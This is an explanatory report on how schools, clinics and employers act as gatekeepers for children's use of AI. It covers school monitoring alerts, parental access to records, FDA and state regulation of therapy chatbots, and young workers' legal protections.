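An unread alert can do far more harm than a false alarm, which takes up half an hour of a school's time and causes a pupil some embarrassment. In 2021 an inquest in England found that a girl named Frankie had used her school's devices during the school day to read material describing suicide and self-harm. Her case is one reason the government now expects schools to monitor pupils' online activity as well as filter it.

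Schools must act on any information they hold that indicates potential harm, according to *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), guidance from the UK Safer Internet Centre. The center distinguishes software that only sends alerts to the school from services in which an outside company helps staff manage them. It warns that alert-only software works best when the school has enough safeguarding staff to interpret the alerts. A school with one overworked safeguarding lead would do better to buy a service that helps manage a few alerts than software that sends hundreds.

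American schools have a legal incentive to limit monitoring. A family suing over a failure of supervision has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and an unopened alert is strong evidence that it was. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a district to collect as little as possible. The federal filtering law requires some monitoring but largely lets schools decide how closely they watch. English schools have less freedom to limit what they collect, because statutory guidance expects them to have monitoring in place.

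### Silencing the child who needs help

Pupils may stop writing about important things if they know adults can read what they write. After a girl named Zoe Reiland learned that her district in Owasso, Oklahoma, used Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. The Vancouver counselor said pupils find workarounds once they know the software is flagging them.

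Pupils may lose trust in teachers as well. In Durham, North Carolina, a teacher promised a pupil confidentiality for an assignment about mental health, and Gaggle then alerted school officials to what the pupil had disclosed. According to a classmate, nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew the school was testing the software. Because of another alert there, a pupil's unsupportive family reportedly learned that the pupil was LGBTQ+. The school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. In CDT's survey that year, 19% of pupils at schools with monitoring software said it had outed them or someone they knew.

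Patterson responds that a school laptop is the wrong place for unlimited self-exploration, and that the school will be held liable if a pupil makes a threat on it. This argument is reasonable for threats but less convincing for an AI tutor, which invites a child to talk. A child who moves to an ordinary chatbot on her phone loses the tutor's safeguards, and the school can't see her conversations there.

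If ten of the 40 pupils in crisis in the invented district stopped confiding in the tutor because they felt watched, a detector that caught 90% of the other 30 would find 27. A detector that caught only 75% but left all 40 willing to talk would find 30. No study has measured how many pupils stop confiding when they are monitored, so a school shouldn't assume that closer monitoring always finds more children.

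Pupils who know they are being monitored may still ask for help. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking knew that a staff member read what Gaggle flagged, and used the system to ask for help. A teacher with 28 years' experience, interviewed for *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), thought pupils' fear of AI monitoring depended on the teacher's personality and on how much they trusted the teacher. A school could build some of that trust by telling pupils which kinds of messages reach an adult, and who that adult is.

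Narrow alerts for serious danger seem better than general access to pupils' chats because they produce fewer false alarms and leave more of a child's conversation private. The English reports on every pupil's emotional engagement are harder to justify, since the department cites no evidence that they identify children whom the alerts miss. If a school uses these reports, they should go to the safeguarding lead, who is better placed than a class teacher to decide whether a lonely pupil needs a conversation.

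### Nights, weekends and holidays

An American school with seven-hour days and a 180-day year is open for about 14% of the hours in a year. The tutor and the software that monitors it can run day and night, all year. O'Daffer and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 monitoring companies offered monitoring around the clock.

England's standards treat a spike in night-time use as a sign of distress but don't specify who should respond at night. The product should send high-risk alerts to the safeguarding lead "within an agreed timescale", and each school decides when its staff act on incidents. Under long-standing statutory guidance, the safeguarding lead or a deputy should be available during school hours in term time, and each school decides on cover at other times. An AI tutor can therefore meet the standard by sending an alert at 1 a.m. on a Saturday in August to a safeguarding lead who is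 asleep and on holiday.

Gaggle phones school officials when it thinks a pupil is in imminent danger. If nobody answers, it may in rare cases ask the police to check on the pupil. Techdirt's *Always-On School Surveillance Tech Is Sending Cops To Deal With At-Risk Students* describes how police in Neosho went to a family's home in the middle of the night after software on the daughter's computer raised an alert. Such a visit may save a life, but it is frightening if the alarm is false.

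Quick access to alerts can also weaken privacy. Gaggle lets anyone with the link open the screenshots behind an alert for 72 hours without logging in, so that emergency contacts can read them quickly on their phones at night. Before Gaggle introduced the 72-hour limit, Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents.

Even good night cover reaches only some of the people flagged. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied an AI mental health chatbot for adults. In the second phase, clinicians were on call 24 hours a day, five days a week, and software checked each conversation for signs of suicide risk after it ended. Clinicians began trying to contact a flagged person after 11.5 minutes on average, but reached only 73 of the 172 people flagged, or 42%. All of them had joined a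 study and knew that somebody might call. A school can do better in term time by finding the pupil in class the next morning, but not during vacations.

The invented district's 236 alerts a month come to about eight a day. If trained reviewers cut them to 54, there would be fewer than two a day, which an on-call staff member, perhaps shared with neighboring districts, could handle. That person could phone a parent or a crisis line without knowing the child, and school staff who do know the child could follow up in the morning. A district that can't arrange this should turn off the tutor when its cover ends and show a crisis line number in its place. Some pupils would use their phones instead, but the district would no longer be implying that someone was monitoring their conversations.

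### Alerting the school or the parents

Parents are usually the nearest adults at night and during the summer holidays. OpenAI sends its ChatGPT alerts to linked parents, while under England's standards an AI tutor's alerts go to the safeguarding lead. In Vancouver, the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases, according to the counselor.

A parent can sit with a child at midnight, remove pills from a bathroom cabinet and take her to a hospital. But some children write to a chatbot because of what a parent is doing to them, and automatically alerting that parent could put them in more danger. The Durham pupil's experience shows that even an alert about self-harm can reveal something else. At the invented rates, an automatic system would also wrongly tell about 200 families a month that their child might be in crisis.

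A person should therefore read the alert before anyone contacts the family. If the message suggests that someone at home is the danger, the school should treat it like any other disclosure of abuse and go to child protection services, or to the police if the child is in immediate danger. Otherwise, if the risk looks immediate, the school should tell the parents at once. For less urgent alerts, the safeguarding lead can talk to the pupil first and ask how she wants her parents to find out. A 16-year-old's wishes should usually carry more weight than a seven-year-old's.

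Alerts don't work if the contact details are wrong. In Emma's case in North Carolina, her family's lawyers say the alert went to a counselor who had left nine months earlier. England's standards require the supplier to confirm the safeguarding lead's details before the tutor starts and to let the school update them easily, but people change jobs mid-year. A supplier could send a test alert every month and pause the tutor if nobody acknowledged it. This would be cheap to build and would show within weeks that a counselor had left.

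## Clinics and employers

Most of the evidence on institutions as gatekeepers comes from schools. Unlike schools, clinics have licensed staff and a stricter privacy law, while employers usually have neither.

### How AI reaches young patients

Chatbots are only one of the ways a child can encounter a clinic's AI. A symptom checker may ask about her fever and suggest whether she needs an appointment. When she or her parents write to the clinic through a patient portal, the website where patients read their records and message staff, AI may draft the reply. During the visit, an AI scribe may listen and write the notes while other software estimates her risk of an illness. Between visits, she may use a mental-health chatbot that her therapist recommended.

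A clinician chooses or checks most of these tools, examines one patient at a time, and can lose a license for careless work. The learned intermediary doctrine assumes this kind of relationship. But a pediatrician who recommends a chatbot may know no more than a teacher about how often it gives dangerous answers. Wayne Goodman, who chairs psychiatry at Baylor College of Medicine, told a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory panel that he would want regular feedback from such a tool because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription" (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*).

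Expertise also varies with size, as it does among school districts. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that large academic medical centers scrutinize AI tools closely. A practice with two doctors, like a district with three schools, tends to have less expertise.

AI scribes are particularly weak at recording children's appointments. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, of whom 141 used scribes. Nearly a third of the scribe users saw errors often or always, most frequently when several people were talking. A young child's appointment usually includes a parent, so a scribe could record the parent's symptoms as the child's. Only 63% of the scribe users routinely asked for consent.

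### What studies of young patients have found

Generative mental-health chatbots, which compose their own replies, have the least evidence to support them. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 review that pooled studies of adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress overall. Retrieval chatbots, which pick from replies that people wrote in advance, were the most reliable, while results for generative ones varied. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review covering depression and anxiety, found no robust evidence for chatbots built on language models, because the few trials were small.

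Some newer trials excluded minors. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week comparison of generative and scripted versions of the Woebot chatbot in 160 participants, all 18 or older. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to a group that only completed assessments. A clinic that gave one of these generative chatbots to a 14-year-old would have to guess whether the adult results applied to her.

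AI that helps clinicians diagnose young children has better evidence. Moen (2026), who writes for an app company, notes in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* that the FDA's list of authorized AI devices includes six diagnostic aids for autism. One of them, Canvas Dx, combines a parent's answers, a clinician's answers and home videos. In its main trial, at 14 US sites, specialists separately assessed 425 children aged 18 months to six years. The specialists agreed with 81% of the device's positive results and 98% of its negative results. However, it gave a result for only about 32% of the children. This leaves a lot of work for the clinician, but giving no result is safer than always giving an answer, as a chatbot does.

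### Parents, portals and a minor's own consent

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) requires clinics, health plans and their "business associates", the companies that handle patients' records for them, to protect those records. A clinic must have a written agreement with its AI supplier, and the supplier must have one with any developer that handles the records. Federal regulators can penalize either company directly. In the hypothetical school district, by contrast, the developer's duties depended mostly on what the supplier had persuaded it to accept.

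HIPAA does not cover a chatbot that a teenager downloads herself, even if her therapist mentioned it. It usually doesn't cover a public school nurse's records either, because those fall under FERPA, the school records law. So the same message about self-harm can have quite different legal protection depending on which institution supplied the chatbot.

HIPAA also treats parents differently from FERPA. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025), a letter from the office in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that enforces HIPAA, sets out the general rule that a parent acts for the child and may see the child's records. There are three exceptions:

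- the child lawfully consented to the care and the law didn't require a parent's consent
- a court, or someone it appointed, directed the care
- the parent agreed that the child and the clinician could keep it confidential

A clinician may also refuse to recognize a parent as a child's representative if the clinician reasonably concludes in that child's case that she may be suffering abuse or that the parent's access could endanger her.

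Suppose a 16-year-old lives in a state where she can consent to treatment for a sexually transmitted infection. Depending on state law, her clinic may be able to withhold those records from her mother, but it must still show her mother the records of a broken wrist. The clinic therefore has to keep the confidential records separate, and so does any AI that writes notes or answers questions. An AI scribe that summarized the whole visit in one note could reveal the confidential part as soon as the note appeared in the patient portal. Teenagers and caregivers interviewed for *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* recommended removing confidential discussions from notes.

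Clinics can also err by keeping too much from parents. After Fairview Health Services refused parents portal access for children over 12, the enforcement office confirmed that HIPAA permits parents to see their minor children's records, according to HIPAA Journal. The office now calls parental access an enforcement priority and expects clinics to change portal defaults that wrongly shut parents out. UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* notes that the letter changed no law, though clinics can expect the office to enforce its interpretation.

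Separate accounts don't solve the problem if parents use their children's logins. Parents or guardians log in directly to at least 64% of teenagers' patient portal accounts, according to earlier research cited by Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*. They tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could tell who had written 2,088 messages sent from teenagers' accounts at Stanford Children's Health. Human reviewers had attributed 1,500 of the messages to parents or guardians and 588 to teenagers. GPT-4 correctly identified 98.3% of the parents' and guardians' messages, but wrongly attributed about 65 of the teenagers' messages to an adult.

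The test used English messages from one hospital system and fewer than 200 patients. It is still the most useful result here for anyone designing a clinic's chatbot, because it shows that someone other than the patient may well be reading the reply. A clinic would mislead a 15-year-old if it told her that her chat was private and then let it appear in an account her father opens.

If a chatbot flags a minor who consented to her own counseling, the software shouldn't notify a parent automatically. HIPAA lets a clinician tell a parent when that is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat, so a person has to judge whether the danger is great enough. Clinics have staff trained to make that judgment, though they may not be available outside office hours.

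### The rule on discriminatory decision tools

Clinics have a duty to check some of their AI tools, and schools have no close equivalent to this duty. Under *45 CFR 92.210* (2024), a federal regulation, a clinic that receives federal money has an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to find decision support tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that each one leads to discrimination. The rule also covers many tools that don't use AI, including formulas, risk scores and screening tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*.

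The rule was still in force as of the most recent official notice. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list 92.210 among the voided sections.

The duty falls on the clinic, even though the clinic didn't write the software. Regulators thought this gatekeeper duty workable, partly because "reasonable efforts" can vary between a large hospital and a small practice. A clinic has to look for tools that use age as an input, but the tool most likely to misjudge a nine-year-old may be one that was developed on adults' records and ignores age. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to that tool, but the clinic would have less reason to examine it.

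The rule also doesn't cover a chatbot that only talks to a patient, unless the clinician uses its results to make decisions. Even where the rule applies, a chatbot that gave everyone equally bad advice wouldn't be discriminating.

### Mental-health chatbots as medical devices

The FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat a disorder as a medical device but leaves many low-risk symptom checkers and wellness apps alone. A company can avoid review by promising better moods instead of treatment for depression. A therapist who recommends a wellness app to a 15-year-old may see little difference between it and an app regulated as a device.

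According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none that uses generative AI. A pilot program called TEMPO lets some companies operate before authorization while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The advisory panel that heard from Goodman in November 2025 considered a hypothetical chatbot that treated depression in adults aged 22 and over. Members were uneasy about even adults using it without a clinician. When the FDA asked about extending it to people aged 21 and younger, the panel's chair, Ami Bhatt, answered, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." Members asked for much more data on children, a clinician to monitor conversations, and a way to switch the app off after a set time. Bhatt also called young people's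 lack of access to care "incredibly unfair". That lack of access is the best argument for allowing such a device at all, because a child on a six-month waiting list has no therapist in the meantime.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on August 18 asking how it should regulate generative AI devices. It proposes assessing them somewhat as the profession assesses doctors, with examinations, supervision and public reporting, and applying more oversight to tools that act more autonomously or could do more harm. It also suggests stricter controls on tools that patients use directly, because patients are less able to spot errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That reasoning applies even more strongly to children.

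The paper also contains an idea that schools could use. A model developer could give the FDA confidential information about its model in a "device master file", and the agency could consult the file when reviewing another company's product built on that model. Under England's school standards, a small supplier has to vouch for a model it can't inspect. A regulator with such a file would know more about the model than the supplier does, though developers could choose not to submit one.

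Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies sent the agency hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to issue guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices this fiscal year. Until then, a clinic can't rely on FDA authorization to decide which generative therapy chatbot is safe for a child.

### State limits on AI therapy

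States have moved faster by using their power to license therapists. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont enacted restrictions on AI therapy chatbots in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Becker's says Rhode Island's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) lists it as in force since June. California's legislature also passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it on September 30 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

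Illinois has one of the strictest laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes but may not let it communicate with clients therapeutically or "detect emotions or mental states". The fine can reach $10,000 per violation. In contrast, England expects AI products used in schools to detect signs of distress and alert staff. An Illinois therapist whose mood app sent such alerts might be breaking the law, even though the alerts could save a patient. The law's definition of a licensed professional also excludes physicians, so these limits don't appear to apply to pediatricians.

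Nevada's limits also apply to schools, which may not use AI to do the job of a counselor, psychologist or social worker. Quartz (2026) interprets this to mean that staff can't give an AI tool a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis. On that reading, a Nevada district would need legal advice before turning on its AI tutor's self-harm alerts. A detector that only forwards a message to a counselor arguably isn't doing the counselor's job, but districts have reason to check because the fine can reach $15,000.

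Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) is more precise. It allows AI to take part in therapeutic conversation only while a clinician is taking part live, and reading the transcript afterwards doesn't count. Therapists may still recommend journaling, mood tracking and safety planning tools that don't diagnose or treat a disorder and that clearly state they are no substitute for care. They need written consent before AI records a session, and they can't turn away a client who refuses. Colorado lets children aged 12 and over consent to psychotherapy themselves, so a 12-year-old may be able to refuse the recording, a choice pupils rarely have about an AI tutor.

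The consumer protection part of the Colorado law also exempts therapists from liability for defects that are the fault of the AI system's "developer or deployer". The exemption doesn't cover malpractice, and a clinic that runs its own chatbot might count as the deployer. But it is a rare example of lawmakers protecting professionals who use an AI system from liability for faults they couldn't have prevented.

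Utah allows mental-health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI, and bars companies from selling what users type or using it to target advertising. A teenager in Salt Lake City can therefore use a chatbot that a Chicago therapist may not be able to offer a teenage patient. No study has yet compared how teenagers fare in the two places.

### Workers and apprentices under 18

Roughly two million Americans aged 16 and 17 have jobs, many of them in restaurants and shops. They are likely to encounter AI in software for hiring, shift schedules or customer questions. An apprentice in an office may get the same writing assistant as everyone else. Employers have usually bought these tools for adults and may not have considered the few minors who use them.

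Labor law protects young workers mainly from physical danger and long hours. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act bars workers under 18 from hazardous jobs such as operating a forklift. It limits 14- and 15-year-olds to three hours of work on a school day and forbids them to work after 7 p.m. for most of the year. If AI scheduling software scheduled a 15-year-old to work until 9 p.m. in October, the employer would be breaking the law, regardless of who wrote the software. The act does not regulate chatbot conversations with young workers.

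English law is broader, requiring employers to assess risks to workers under 18, taking account of their inexperience and immaturity, and to tell parents about the risks if the child is still of compulsory school age. An employer could reasonably include AI tools in that assessment. Apprentices under 18 also have a training provider with its own safeguarding duties, so someone outside the workplace should be able to help.

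US privacy law gives teenage workers little protection. COPPA covers only children under 13, and employers can generally read what staff type on work systems, especially after giving notice. However, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits employers to job-related health questions, so a company that scanned apprentices' chats for signs of depression could be making an unlawful inquiry. Schools that accept federal internet discounts, by contrast, must monitor pupils' online activity. AI companies' rules on human review also cover apprentices, but an apprentice cannot easily check that a manager followed them.

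Workplace accounts may also breach the AI companies' age terms. A manager who tells a 17-year-old to open a personal account with Anthropic's chatbot is asking her to break the rules. If the company instead lets her use an in-house assistant built on Anthropic's models, it becomes, in the literal sense, an organization serving minors. An employer setting up a laptop for a new hire under 18 is unlikely to collect the parental consent that OpenAI's services agreement requires. A supermarket chain with teenage cashiers would breach Google's age limit by building a staff assistant on the ordinary Gemini API.

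There appears to be no published study of how workplace AI affects workers under 18. The best-known failure was in data security. In June 2025 two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, logged in to the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot with "123456" as both username and password. They could have reached as many as 64 million application records. Some of the applicants were probably minors, since McDonald's hires many teenagers. The supplier, Paradox.ai, had left an old test account open, much as Illuminate had left a former employee's login working, and a restaurant owner could not have known about it.

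### Counseling apps for employees' children

Some employers offer counseling apps or helplines to their staff's families. The company may not know the name of a child who uses one. That child may be seven or 25, because health plans that cover employees' children must usually do so until they turn 26.

In the United States, which laws apply depends on how the employer provides the app. If the app is part of a private employer's group health plan, HIPAA covers the plan and its suppliers, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires the people who run the plan to choose and monitor those suppliers prudently. ERISA usually lets a family recover a benefit the plan owed, but not damages for an injury. An app offered separately as a perk may fall outside both laws, leaving consumer protection rules and, for children under 13, COPPA.

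Consent is simpler here than in schools because the employee is often the child's parent and can read the terms, agree to them and delete the app without asking an administrator. This may be less convenient for an older child, such as a 15-year-old who wants help with a problem at home but depends on an account her mother opened.

Another federal law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, limits what the employer can learn. It counts a child's illness as genetic information about the parent who works there, so the app's supplier should normally give the employer only totals. This protects the family by keeping a manager from finding out, for example, that an employee's daughter has an eating disorder. But an employer that sees only the number of users won't notice that the app gave one of them terrible advice.

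State therapy laws can affect these benefits too. Illinois forbids companies to offer AI therapy "to the public" without a licensed professional, and it is arguable whether employees' families count as the public. Colorado forbids advertising an AI system in a way that leads users to think their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. A human resources leaflet that described a chatbot as "completely confidential" could break that rule.

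An employer considering a family AI app as a benefit should ask the supplier for the app's minimum age and which model it uses, because the model developer's age terms also apply to the app. The employer should also ask for evidence gathered with children, though the supplier will probably have little.

### The three institutions compared

The table separates the two ways employers provide AI to minors because the employer's position is so different in each. It covers US law unless otherwise noted.

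| | School | Clinic | Employer of a minor | Employer offering a benefit to staff's children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Supervise pupils as a careful parent would, though immunity often blocks lawsuits | Meet professional standards, protect records, check decision tools for discrimination | Obey child labor and safety law; in England, assess risks to young workers | Choose suppliers prudently if the benefit is part of a health plan |
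| Expertise | Knows the child over years; AI skills mostly in large districts | Trained to judge risk in one patient; AI skills mostly in large centers | Knows the job; rarely trained to notice a child at risk | Never meets the child |
| Control over settings | Who uses the tool and when; little over its answers | Which patients get it and what a parent sees in the portal | Administrator settings designed for adults | Almost none after choosing the supplier |
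| Power to refuse | Strong for a separate tool, weak for AI bundled into essential software | Strong for a chatbot, weaker for AI built into the records system | Strong, since under-18s can usually do the job without the tool | Strong |
| Child's freedom to decline | Small, because attendance and schoolwork are compulsory | Larger, though a parent may decide and the child may need the care | Can quit, but may lose pay or a qualification | Large, unless a parent insists |

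Employers are the weakest gatekeepers once a conversation with an AI has gone wrong. Teachers and clinicians must report suspected abuse in every US state, but a shop manager has that duty in only some. The manager who reads a worrying message also sets the worker's shifts, so a 17-year-old has good reason to hide her distress from him. The law that keeps employers from prying into workers' health also gives them a reason not to look for such messages. When an employer offers AI as a benefit for employees' children, it has no relationship with the child through which it could help.

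Employers are much better placed to decide who gets a tool. They have each worker's date of birth in the payroll system, so they can keep under-18s off an unsuitable assistant without guessing anyone's age. A retailer with 100,000 staff can also demand more from a supplier than most school districts can. If it gives 16-year-olds an AI assistant, it could ask the supplier for an under-18 setting and name someone other than their manager for them to talk to.
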